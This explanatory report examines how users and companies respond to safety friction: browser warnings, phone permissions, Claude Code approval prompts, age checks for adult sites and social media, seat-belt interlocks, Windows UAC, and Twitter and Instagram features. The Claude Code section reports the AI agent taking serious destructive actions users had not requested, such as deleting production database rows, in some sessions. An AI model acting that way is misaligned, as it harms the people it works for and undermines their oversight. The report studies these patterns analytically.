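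*Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) examined the causes of the false alarms in a sample of more than 300 million certificate errors in Chrome. More than half came from the user's own device or network, and one common cause was a wrong clock. Chrome could tell those people to correct the clock, which removes the warning for good. A better-worded warning would still have wasted their time, because there was no attack.

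### Phone permissions

Android phones used to list all of an app's permissions at installation, and the user could accept the whole list or do without the app. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups 17% paid attention to the list, and only 3% of the people in the survey correctly answered three questions about what permissions meant. Unlike the browser logs, these samples are small and the data are partly self-reported, but the two methods found the same rate of attention.

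In 2015 Android 6.0 began to ask for sensitive permissions one at a time, while the app was running, and users could refuse one and keep the app. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs*, followed 157 volunteers for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of requests and refused about one in six, even though they had installed the apps themselves. Much of the increase in refusals is probably because users no longer have to give up an app to refuse a permission, and often lose only a minor feature, such as a game's access to their contacts.

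In 2020, Android 11 added the choice to allow access "only this time" and began withdrawing permissions from apps that a user hasn't opened for several months. It also stops an app from showing a request again after the user has refused it twice. In coding agents, "don't ask again" usually saves an approval rather than a refusal.

### Claude Code in mid-2026

Claude Code users approve a far larger share of permission prompts than phone owners do. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It doesn't say whether it measured both figures the same way, so the rise may not reflect a real change in behavior.

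Neither number measures how carefully people read. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 approval prompts. Ten are for actions that would do serious damage, and another 290 are for harmless but unwanted actions, such as running the wrong set of tests. A developer who reads everything and refuses all 300 has an approval rate of 97%. A second developer also refuses the 290 unwanted actions, which are easy to spot, but misses nine of the ten dangerous ones. This developer is nearly useless as a safeguard but has almost the same approval rate, 97.09%.

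Dangerous commands seem to be rare in real work. Anthropic collected only 52 from its employees' sessions to test its classifier. It says the number is small because Claude had to attempt something dangerous and someone had to capture and label the attempt.

Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission requests, so as a group they don't just approve whatever appears. Plans also appear once per task, are written in ordinary language, and concern what users want done, which they know well. Permission prompts appear in the middle of the work and concern technical details.

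But rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one, since plans are often incomplete or differ from what the user had in mind, so a rejection doesn't show that the user caught a danger. Perfectly attentive users might reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands because those were the shares that needed changes. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful than average, or have harder tasks. The gap between the two rates makes inattention to the prompts more plausible, but measuring inattention requires knowing which prompts were dangerous, as Anthropic did when it planted a dangerous one in each tester's session.

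Users' settings are clearer evidence of what they think of the prompts, because changing a setting is deliberate. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets Claude run certain shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are very broad. Five percent of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent, since a Python program can also delete files. Almost all rule-writers gave Claude one of these broad permissions if the percentages refer to all active users, and about half did if they refer only to rule-writers.

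By a looser measure, 62% of users had either used the bypass mode, which skips all permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This measure counts someone who sensibly stopped Claude from asking about one harmless test command the same as someone who switched off every prompt for a month.

The most serious figure is the 25% of interactive sessions that began in bypass mode. This is a share of sessions, so people who use Claude Code all day count for more than occasional users. Some of these sessions may have run on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, where the prompts would protect little, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. Gusto, a payroll company that Anthropic presents as a satisfied customer, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of permission prompts and were moving towards bypassing the checks entirely.

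Anthropic also had an AI model review real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. The model graded how serious any damage was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

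These sessions were not a random sample, and users had chosen their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If people followed that advice, manual sessions would include more of the work where mistakes are serious, and this would explain part of the gap. The 6.3% figure still shows that manual approval, as people practise it, lets some serious harm through.

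The settings and the tester experiment give a rough estimate of how much the prompts protected people before auto mode became the default. If prompts were off in a quarter of sessions, and users in the other sessions refused 13.6% of dangerous commands as the testers did, the prompts stopped about 10% of such commands. Developers guarding their own code might refuse twice as many, in which case the prompts stopped about 20%. Both estimates assume that every dangerous command in the remaining sessions triggered a prompt, which is unlikely because of the broad rules users set themselves.

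## Age checks: evidence from traffic data and surveys

An age check mostly burdens adults for the sake of children, many of whom would rather get past it, whereas a second login step protects the person who completes it. Both adults and children therefore have a reason to move to sites without age checks. Researchers can measure this shift unusually well because governments introduced the checks on known dates.

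### How a site checks someone's age

Self-declaration requires the least effort from a visitor. Age inference also requires little effort, because software estimates the user's age from their activity on the service.

Other methods rely on records a company already holds. An email check uses records of where else someone has used the address, for example with a utility company. A British mobile operator can confirm the adult-content filter on a phone is off, and a bank can confirm a customer is over 18. Credit cards work as evidence of age because British lenders issue them only to adults.

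Facial age estimation guesses a person's age from a selfie or short video. Photo-ID matching compares the photo on an identity document with one taken on the spot. Both work better with liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Some digital identity services also let people reuse one proof of age on several sites.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a research centre, warns that the most common age-check systems make users either identify themselves or send an image of their face to the checking company. It expects parental consent or a simple declaration to often be the most practical option for under-18s, although it is hard to verify that a consenting adult is the child's parent.

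Estimating age from a face is least useful for people close to the age limit. Suppose the software's estimates vary around a person's true age with a standard deviation of three years. If a site admits anyone who looks 18 or older, about 37% of 17-year-olds get in. If it admits only people who look at least 25, fewer than 1% of them do, but 84% of 22-year-olds have to prove their age in another way. This higher threshold, called a challenge age, lets in fewer children but makes more adults do a second check.

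### What the Online Safety Act requires

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires strong age checks for much adult material. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, explains the rules in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Sites that publish their own pornography have had to check ages since January 2025. Since July 2025, services where users post material, including social networks, have had to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep pornography and content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from under-18s, unless they prohibit all such content.

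Ofcom judges age-check methods by their accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. It lists seven that can meet the standard: checks using email, mobile operators, credit cards, banks, faces, photo ID and digital identity services. It rules out self-declaration, and it left age inference off the list for lack of evidence. A social network can let everyone in and check ages only when someone tries to open adult material. The Act doesn't require services to use these checks to enforce a minimum age of 13.

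Ofcom used its legal powers to collect data from 32 services: 19 for pornography, nine for social media and four for dating. These services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Monthly totals peaked in August, probably because many services did not recheck users who had already passed. Ofcom warns that the services are not a representative sample.

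### Which checks adults will complete

*Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much each age-check method puts adults off. The researchers advertised a study of R-rated romantic films to 1,635 people and sent them to the site of a fictitious age-checking company. The site assigned each person a method at random and appeared to collect the data, but no document or photograph left the person's device.

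| Check | Adults who completed it |
|---|---|
| Tick a box | 99% |
| Email-based estimate | 86% |
| Face estimate | 51% |
| Identity document | 23% |
| Identity document, with a promise to use the data only for the age check | 24% |
| Identity document, with a further promise to delete the data | 27% |
| Identity document and liveness check | 18% |

The privacy promises made no statistically significant difference, so a company probably can't make an unpopular age check acceptable by adding a privacy notice. The differences between methods are more reliable than the levels measured for each method, because the participants had only answered an advertisement and none of them had heard of the checking company. Someone trying to reach a site they use every day might put up with more, or might know of another site that doesn't check ages.

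On the pornography services that Ofcom studied, face estimates made up 68% of completed checks, partly because most of the services offered them. Email and mobile operator checks made up 12% each, although only five services offered email checks and only two offered mobile operator checks. One provider offered five methods, none of them a face estimate, and 55% of its completed checks were by email.

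Twelve of the 19 pornography services offered age checks through digital identity services, but these accounted for only 2% of completed checks. One provider dropped the method after a week because the process was long and users were abandoning it. The law required the company to keep an age check but allowed it to replace a slow method with a quicker one.

Counts of completed checks can't show which method is best at keeping children out. On average, the services classed 57.8% of people who completed a check as over 18 or above the challenge age. The rest included children, but probably also young adults who fell below a challenge age. Ofcom has no figures for each group.

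### American state laws and the evidence from searches

Louisiana's age-check law for pornography sites took effect in January 2023, and more than 20 other states have passed similar laws. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google search data to study how people responded. It compared Pornhub, which complied with the laws, with its main rival, which ignored them.

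The researchers use the synthetic control method to estimate what would have happened to searches in Louisiana without the law. They combine several states that have no such law, weighting each state so that the mixture matches Louisiana's searches as closely as possible before the law. The mixture's later searches are the estimate. A simple comparison of Louisiana's searches before and after the law would include the effects of anything else that changed at the time, and a comparison with one neighbour would assume that the two states were alike.

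Suppose that before the law, searches in Louisiana closely followed a weighted average of searches in two other states, with weights of 60% and 40%. If the average is 80 on Google's scale after the law and Louisiana is at 40, the estimated effect is a fall of 40 points, or 50%. The estimate is wrong if something else affected searches in Louisiana at the same time, or if the law also changed behaviour in the comparison states.

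Because several states adopted laws on different dates, Lang and colleagues used an extension of the method that estimates the trends states share and how strongly each state follows them. Over the three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were an estimated 51% lower than they would have been without the laws, searches for the rival were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher.

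Lang, Listyg and colleagues registered in advance the main analysis for their 2025 preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, which limited their freedom to pick a flattering one. They also ran 3,200 alternative versions. The results for the two sites pointed the same way in at least 98% of them, and the VPN result did in 81%. All the exceptions came from versions that counted from the day a state passed its law instead of the day it took effect.

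The 51% drop and the 48.1% rise are percentages of different totals, so they don't cancel out. Pornhub had about three times as many searches as its rival. If Pornhub had 300 searches and the rival 100, Pornhub would lose 153 and the rival would gain 48. The rival's gain offset about a third of Pornhub's loss, and total searches for the two sites fell by about a quarter.

The 51% also doesn't measure how many people refused to show identification. In almost every state in the data except Louisiana, Pornhub blocked all visitors and gave adults no way to prove their age. In Louisiana it stayed open and used a check that revealed little more than whether a visitor was over 18. Searches for Pornhub there fell by about 35 points on Google's scale, compared with 34 points across all the states. One state is weak evidence, but this suggests that a fairly private check may drive away about as many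 people as blocking everyone does.

### Why searches are not visits

Searches for a site don't reliably measure visits to it. People can visit from a bookmark or by typing the address, and people who search for a site because it is in the news may find they can't get in. Google Trends shows a term's popularity relative to its own peak, not the number of searches. It also doesn't show searchers' ages, so it can't show whether the laws affected children.

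Lang and colleagues found that their search measure correlated with estimates of worldwide visits, at 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for the rival. These correlations come mostly from places and times without an age law. VPN use weakens the match because Google infers location from IP addresses. When someone in Texas connects through another state, their searches drop out of the Texas figures even if their habits haven't changed.

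*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoids this problem by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. The panel company knew where its members lived, so their visits were assigned to the right state even when they used a VPN. The paper compares states where Pornhub had closed with states where it hadn't, or hadn't yet.

Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, close to the fall in searches, but total time on the 25 biggest adult sites fell by only about 10%. Of every 100 hours that members had spent on those sites before, 50 had been on sites that never complied. Of the other 50, 30 stayed on complying sites, 10 moved to non-complying ones, and 10 stopped.

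Brown and colleagues attribute the 30 hours to VPNs, but they didn't observe VPN use directly. They counted all remaining time on complying sites as circumvention, even though some of those sites let people in after an age check. By their figures, about 14 of the 30 hours were on Pornhub. The other 16 were on sites where some users may have passed a check legitimately, or which may have closed later than Pornhub did. The 30 hours are therefore better read as an upper limit on VPN use.

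The panel covered only adults, mostly on desktop computers, and did not record private browsing. The evidence about younger people is mixed. Users aged 18 to 24 cut their time on adult sites less than those aged 25 to 44, which might suggest that teenagers would also cut back less. But on shared computers, time on these sites fell more in homes with children than in homes without, which suggests the opposite.

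Weak compliance explains much of the small overall effect. In August 2025, Georgia Tech researchers crawled the million most popular websites from Georgia and Texas, which both had age-check laws. *Papers, Please* reports that fewer than 15% of the sites that labelled themselves as adult used a detectable age-checking service. The true share is higher, because the crawler looked for only 30 known services and could miss checks behind a login page. But even if the share were several times higher, people could still move to many sites without checks.

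### British sites after July 2025

Compliance has been better in Britain, at least among large sites. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks, up from 41 in August 2025, and another ten blocked British visitors. All of the top ten had checks. In a group of over 200 sites, about 90% of the high-traffic sites had age checks, but no more than 25% of the low-traffic sites did.

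For large sites, losing visitors costs more than paying for age checks and is probably the bigger obstacle. The median service in Ofcom's sample paid about 6p per check. Ofcom used traffic estimates from the analytics company Similarweb to follow about 21,000 adult sites, and their combined daily visitors fell by roughly a third after the checks began. Visits to sites that introduced checks dropped sharply, while visits to a group of 17 sites that never did stayed broadly stable. Ten of those 17 gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

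The number of top-100 sites with age checks has fallen steadily since January 2026, as sites without them have become more popular. A site can drop out of the top 100 because it complied with the law, so compliance among the top 100 looks worse than it would if Ofcom had tracked a fixed list of sites.

Under the company rule, a site complies when the legal penalty F outweighs the profit R it would lose by complying. By July 2026, Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult sites and fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million. Of those 88 sites, 73% had introduced checks or blocked British visitors. This enforcement can change the behaviour of the sites Ofcom reaches, but thousands of small sites remain, so visitors can still move to sites without checks.

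The fall of a third includes children who stopped visiting, adults who gave up, and people who no longer appeared as British because they had already connected to a VPN, so it doesn't measure how many children stopped. According to Ofcom, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, found that 47% of the adults it surveyed said they were watching less pornography since the checks began. The law therefore reduced a legal activity among people it wasn't written for. Some may welcome the change and others may resent it, but visitor counts don't distinguish between them.

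### What younger children did

Ofcom has better evidence on children aged 8 to 14, because it tracked a panel of them using software installed on their devices. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 8% visited a pornography site or app in a month. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks. Of all visits, 65% lasted less than ten seconds and 87% less than 30.

The study counted a visit whenever a page was open for at least a second, and the page may have shown only a request for proof of age. The short visits therefore look like children reaching an age check and leaving, in some cases trying one site after another. Five children visited pornography sites both before and after the law. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but one boy who had used only Pornhub before the law visited 25 different sites after it.

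The panel visited 257 pornography services, of which 121 (47%) had no age check. About 4% of the children visited at least one of those 121 services. Of all the children who visited pornography services, 62% had used a search engine immediately beforehand at least once.

Some sites show a blank page until the visitor passes the age check, while others show blurred or clothed images first. Children spent less time on the sites with a blank page. This suggests that friction works better when it comes earlier, although children may also have chosen those sites for different reasons.

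In these records, checks appear to turn young children away from the sites that have them, while a small determined group finds sites that don't. Five children are far too few to estimate how much the law reduced viewing, and the panel included no one aged 15 to 17.

### How many children say they have got round a check

BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), commissioned by the British government, surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 online in May 2026. It found that 39% had got round an age check at least once, and another 14% had tried and failed. It also found that 53% had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check or one that looked easy.

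The 39% covers every kind of check, including tick boxes, and most reported circumvention was of checks that rely on self-declared age. About 24% of all children had pretended to be older or to be someone else, most often by giving a false birth date. Among those children, 11% had used a relative's identity document, 5% had used someone else's, and 6% had used altered images or disguises. Together, these groups make up at most about 5% of all children. Separately, 10% of all children said they had got round a check with settings or tools that change their apparent location.

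*Are children safer online?* (2026), by the British online safety charity Internet Matters, reports on a survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents (PC Gamer). A third of the children said they had found a way past age checks (Fortune, 2026), and 46% thought the checks were easy to bypass (PC Gamer).

In its *Response to Internet Matters report*, the Age Verification Providers Association argues that the figures are less alarming than they look, because the most common method was entering a false birth date, which 13% of children did. The association represents companies that sell age checks, so it has an interest in distinguishing their products from tick boxes, but the government survey supports the distinction.

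Ofcom asked a narrower question and found a much lower rate. In the past year, 5% of children aged 13 to 17 said they had got round a highly effective age check, while 16% said they knew how. The 5% is close to the share in the government survey who had used documents, altered images or disguises.

| Survey | Ages | What the children said they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMG Research, May 2026 | 11–17 | Got round any age check, ever | 39% |
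| Internet Matters, 2026 | 9–16 | Got past an age check | About a third |
| Ofcom, 2025–26 | 13–17 | Got round a highly effective check in the past year | 5% |

Most of the gap between the three surveys comes from how they define a check. All three estimates may still be too low, because children may not want to admit to breaking rules. In the government survey, most children answered after a parent had handed them the device.

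In the government survey, 51% of the children who had got round a check said they had then seen at least one type of harmful content. When BMG Research asked what would put them off, 44% chose checks that are harder to get round, 40% the threat of a permanent ban, and 39% a message to their parents. Bans and messages to parents would add no friction for anyone who isn't trying to cheat, but children's predictions about their own behaviour are weak evidence that either measure would work.

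### The rise in VPN use

Ofcom first reported that daily users of VPN apps in Britain doubled to about 1.5 million when the age checks began, then fell to 900,000 by November 2025, which suggested that the rise was mostly short-lived curiosity. In July 2026 it published figures from a different data supplier that show a lasting increase, from 1.2 million daily users before the checks to 2.2 million. The newer series is the better guide because it covers a longer period, but both are estimates from app data, and neither shows who the users are or what they are doing.

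Children probably make up a minority of the extra million. In a March 2026 Ofcom survey, 5% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people. Britain has roughly 5.5 million children of that age, so 5% is about 275,000. Even if all of them used a VPN every day and had started because of the new checks, they would account for just over a quarter of the increase.

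Survey estimates of how many children use VPNs differ. *New data shows no rise in children's VPN use* (Freeman-Tayler, 2025) reports an Internet Matters survey in which 8% of children aged 9 to 17 had used one in the past year, with no significant change over two years. BMG Research found that 22% of children aged 11 to 17 had used one in the past three months and 26% had ever used one. Ofcom's figure for the past six months was 25%.

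Differences in age don't explain the gap between the two surveys. Internet Matters found that 11% of children aged 15 to 17 had used a VPN, compared with 31% of 16- and 17-year-olds in the government survey. Growth in VPN use between the surveys explains only a little of the gap. About a quarter of the VPN users in the government survey had started in the previous six months, after Internet Matters finished its fieldwork. Based on when children said they started, about 18 to 20% of all children had already used a VPN by late 2025, more than twice what Internet Matters found. The rest of the gap must come from how the surveys recruited children or worded the question.

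Many of these children used a VPN for reasons other than avoiding age checks. The most common reason they gave BMG Research was to keep their activity private, and 43% of child users said a parent paid for the VPN. Some live in homes where a VPN runs on every device, so they might avoid a British age check without trying to.

### Social media and under-16 rules

Age checks have had less effect on social media than on pornography sites. In Ofcom's surveys, 73% of children aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing at least one piece of harmful content online in a four-week period in late 2025, compared with 70% before the July duties. Ineffective checks are only one possible reason, since a platform that knows a user is 14 must still identify harmful posts and keep them out of that user's feed.

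Four of the nine social media services in Ofcom's sample relied mainly on age inference. Ofcom compared how many users these services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used them. Some services' counts were consistently lower, which suggests that they had missed many children. Part of the gap may be because Ofcom's estimates included people who weren't logged in. In July 2026 the regulator opened an investigation into TikTok's age checks (Young, 2026, *Ofcom investigates TikTok over 'serious doubts' its age checks work*).

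Dating apps are for adults only and use stronger checks, but older teenagers still got in. In December 2025, 12% of British internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three biggest dating apps, the same share as in May. The December figure comes from only 118 teenagers, so a fall of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed. Some of the apps lacked a challenge age or liveness detection at the time, but have since begun to add them.

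Australia went further in December 2025 and required large social platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. A month later its online safety regulator, eSafety, reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The platforms acted on a large scale, but one child can have several accounts, and a child who loses one can open another with a false age or use an adult's. Brown and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bursztyn and colleagues in which Australian teenagers reported using VPNs to evade the restrictions. The time under-16s still spend on the platforms would be a better measure of the rule's effect.

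Britain plans to introduce its own under-16 rule in spring 2027. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) considers how services could check whether users are at least 16. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* lists the four methods Ofcom identified: facial age estimation, banking checks, digital identity and photo ID. Sixteen- and 17-year-olds who have no photo ID will probably have to get one. Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026) reports that many adults will also have to verify their age.

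A rule at 16 is harder to apply than one at 18. Face estimates are unreliable near the limit, and people just over 16 are less likely to have a bank account or valid passport. If a platform uses a challenge age, most 16- and 17-year-olds will face a second check, while a 40-year-old may pass with a quick selfie.

### AI chatbots

UK children are more likely than adults to use AI chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults use them, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. A chatbot company that wants to treat children differently has to either ask everyone for proof of age or guess who is a child.

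In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT, using signals such as how old an account is, when its owner is active, and the owner's stated age. If the system predicts that someone is probably under 18, ChatGPT limits material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can restore the full version with a selfie check.

An invented example shows why this appeals to a company. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the model identifies 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It then restricts 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people it restricts are adults. If about half of those adults complete a face check, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, about 22 stay in the restricted version. Requiring the same check of all 900 adults before they can use the product would turn away about 440.

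The ten minors the model misses get the adult version without doing anything, and outsiders can't tell how many there really are. Ofcom's comparison of social networks suggests that a company's own system can miss many more. The model also needs time to gather signals, so a new user must either start in the restricted version or go unprotected at first. But teenagers whom ChatGPT restricts can still use it for homework, so they have less reason to switch to a rival than people whom a site blocks completely.

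Predicting age from behaviour suits Claude less well because Anthropic restricts the chatbot to adults. Ofcom reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, considers that such predictions can't make up for a weak or missing age check on entry when a service bans younger users. Anthropic has asked some Claude users for an identity document, and some of them objected publicly.

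Complaints are a poor measure of how much business a company loses to such a check, because some people leave without complaining and others complain but comply. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, only 18 to 27% of adults completed an identity check, but the participants had little reason to persist. Someone who relies on Claude for work has more to lose by refusing, though they can also easily switch to a rival chatbot. To learn which of these matters more, Anthropic would have to compare the people it asked with similar users it didn't ask, and count how many in each group were still using Claude a few months later.

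## How companies removed friction from cars, operating systems and social media

Many of the largest pornography sites introduced age checks because Ofcom could fine them if they didn't. Without such a penalty, a company can withdraw a safeguard whenever it likes. It may do so because the safeguard doesn't work, or because it works but annoys customers or shortens the time they spend on the product. Companies seldom admit to the second reason, so their measurements from before the change and the safeguard's replacement, if any, are better evidence of why they removed it than their own explanation. A company that still wants to prevent the harm will usually try something else.

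### The seat-belt interlock

From August 1973 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required new cars to have an ignition interlock, which let the engine start only after the driver had sat down and pulled out or buckled the seat belt. The interlock replaced a buzzer and flashing light, which drivers had defeated by fastening the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004).

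The regulator had done little testing. In the one study it funded beforehand, drivers of rental cars wore belts on 23% of trips with no reminder, about 50% with a buzzer and 56% with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

Observers at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas later found a much clearer difference in ordinary traffic. Belt use was 59% in 1974 cars, which had the interlock, and 28% in 1973 cars, which had the buzzer. Among 1972 cars it was 25% with a buzzer and 23% without. The buzzer had seemed to work on renters, but it made almost no difference to belt use among owners, who had more reason to disable it.

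The interlock clearly worked at first, but drivers hated it. Only 11 to 14% of Americans wore belts at the time, according to the Marist Poll, and drivers also couldn't idle the engine or move the car a few feet without buckling up. In 1974, after many complaints, Congress barred the regulator from requiring either the interlock or a continuous buzzer. The National Academies reported that the ban was still in force three decades later.

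Many owners disconnected the interlock before Congress acted. A later government survey found belt use of only 29.2% in 1974 cars, about eight percentage points above the 21.1% in 1976 models, according to Automotive Fleet. This survey and the earlier one that found 59% may have covered different places, so the size of the drop is approximate.

A light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds replaced the ignition interlock. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical basis for that duration. In a test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without it. Belt use reached 75% by 2002, mainly because states passed belt laws and the police enforced them. Carmakers lobbied hard for those laws because the federal government had offered to consider dropping its requirement for automatic restraints if the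 laws covered two-thirds of the population.

A milder interlock might have lasted. In an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, about 80% of participants found it acceptable for a car to lock the gearshift until they buckled up, but only 32% favoured an ignition interlock, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. The figures aren't directly comparable, because people can accept a device without favouring it, but the gearshift lock does let an unbuckled driver start the engine and sit in a parked car.

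### User Account Control in Windows

Microsoft's Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, introduced User Account Control, which asked for approval before any change to the system. Fathi, a Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, reported in the October 2008 post *User Account Control* that people saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions in the first months. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of the prompts. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. One user complained of constant questions about "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do".

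The prompts changed how developers wrote software. By August 2008 the number of applications and tasks that triggered a prompt had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149, partly because developers had rewritten programs that unnecessarily required full control of the computer. These changes make a computer safer even if its owner never reads a prompt. Some of the decline may also have come from people installing less software as their computers aged.

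Over the same period, the share of sessions with a prompt fell from 50% to 33%, but the approval rate rose slightly, to 91%. If fewer needless interruptions made people more careful, we might expect them to refuse more often. This is weak evidence against that idea, because approval doesn't measure attention and a third of sessions still contained a prompt.

Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* (2009) describes four settings for Windows 7 in place of Vista's single strict one. The new default still prompted when a program tried to change the system, but not when the user changed Windows settings. Microsoft promised 29% fewer prompts, according to Computerworld. Windows components had produced about 40% of all prompts in Vista, so Microsoft could have achieved a 29% cut by fixing its own software.

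The change weakened security. Readers who commented on Microsoft's announcement asked how Windows would tell a person's clicks from those of a program imitating them. The distinction had hardly mattered under the old setting, because every change triggered a prompt on a protected screen that other programs could not reach, but under the new setting malware could benefit from imitating the user.

Microsoft also redesigned the message. In its laboratory, 83% of the people who saw the new designs could explain why the prompt had appeared. Fathi gave no sample sizes and didn't say whether these people were also better at refusing dangerous requests. Microsoft was still trying to prevent the same harm, and users could restore Vista's behaviour by moving a slider.

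### Twitter and Facebook around the 2020 election

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the American presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button to open a box for a comment. People could leave the box empty and share the tweet as before, with about one extra tap. Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020) reported on 12 November that retweets had fallen by 23%, quote tweets, which carry a comment, had risen by 26%, and the two combined had fallen by 20%.

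Those three numbers are consistent only if quote tweets made up about 6% of all sharing before the change. The additional quote tweets therefore replaced fewer than one in ten of the lost retweets, so the box mostly led people to share less rather than comment more.

Twitter presented the decline as a success, because it had slowed misleading information along with everything else. It left the change in place "for now", and MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020) reported that the prompt would stay. Twitter withdrew the prompt on 16 December, explaining in an update to the same post that 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. In tweets reproduced by 9to5Mac, Twitter also cited the 20% fall in sharing, which it had presented as a success in November. The update left out this reason.

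Independent research supports the complaint about quality. In *The effect of affordance on deliberation when retweeting*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023) found that people took longer to quote a tweet while the prompt was in place, but on average their comments were not longer or more thoughtful. Only people who had often used quote tweets before became more deliberate. The extra time may just have been spent typing.

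Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, used more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets to measure how the prompt affected news sharing. Retweets of these outlets fell by over 15% on average, and unreliable outlets lost no more than reliable ones. The decline was about 20% for liberal outlets and 5% for conservative ones. They attribute the difference to conservative users ignoring the prompt more often. Visits to the outlets' websites also fell. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) makes the general point that extra effort slows harmful and harmless sharing alike, which applies to a prompt shown on every retweet.

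The prompt failed to make people think, but it probably reduced how often they shared false stories, because they shared less of almost everything. Both the failure and the drop in sharing gave Twitter reason to remove it, and we can't tell from the company's public statements which mattered more.

Twitter reversed two other changes on 12 November, and their effects are easier to judge. It had stopped recommending tweets liked by other people or written by accounts those people followed, but it resumed these recommendations after finding that the change had no statistically significant effect on misinformation. It had also required its staff to add an explanation to each trending topic before showing it. Reports of abuse connected with trends fell significantly, but there were fewer trends to show, so Twitter ended the requirement. It kept the prompt to read an article before sharing it,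 at least for the time being.

Facebook's temporary measures for the same election mostly changed how posts were ranked, so users saw no extra step. In an earlier version of their paper, Ershov and Morales found that Facebook's changes to its news feed also reduced the sharing of news. Facebook switched many of the measures off after the election and restored some after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Frances Haugen, a former employee who leaked internal documents, told a Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that the company had put growth ahead of safety. Facebook disputed this and described the measures as blunt emergency tools that also held back legitimate posts. Outsiders had little evidence to settle the dispute because they could not see when each measure started or stopped.

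### Instagram's daily limit

Starting in 2018, Instagram let people set a daily time limit of as little as five or ten minutes, after which it sent a reminder, according to MacRumors' *Instagram Limits Users' Ability to Limit How Much Time They Spend* (2022). In February 2022 it raised the minimum to 30 minutes without announcing the change, which the news site TechCrunch noticed. The new menu listed the longest limits first, starting at three hours, 9to5Mac reported.

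According to a spokesperson quoted in *Instagram just made it harder to limit your time on the app* (Vanian, 2022), Instagram made the change "to avoid sending people multiple notifications at the same time". It had recently introduced Take a Break, which offered reminders at ten-minute intervals.

The daily limit counted total time over the day, but Take a Break counts the minutes in a single visit, according to Meta's *Well-being tools*. A person who opens Instagram 12 times a day for five minutes each time would have reached a ten-minute daily limit on the second visit, but would never see a break reminder.

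Meta, which owns Instagram, had reported the first fall in Facebook's users weeks earlier, and several news outlets linked that fall to Instagram's removal of the short limits. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because any change made by a company that reports quarterly falls within about seven weeks of a report. Instagram published nothing on whether the short limits had reduced anyone's use, so we can't say whether it removed a tool that worked.

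Evidence about the replacement came out in 2026, when four states took Meta to trial in California. According to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, the former Meta data scientist George Volichenko testified that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had switched on Take a Break and then taken the break. An internal document cited by Michigan Public (2026) put use by teenagers at 1.8% at one point. The definitions probably differ, but both figures are low. In 2021 Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had said publicly that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. If 1.8% of teenage users set a reminder and 90% of those keep it, about 1.6% of teenage users have it on.

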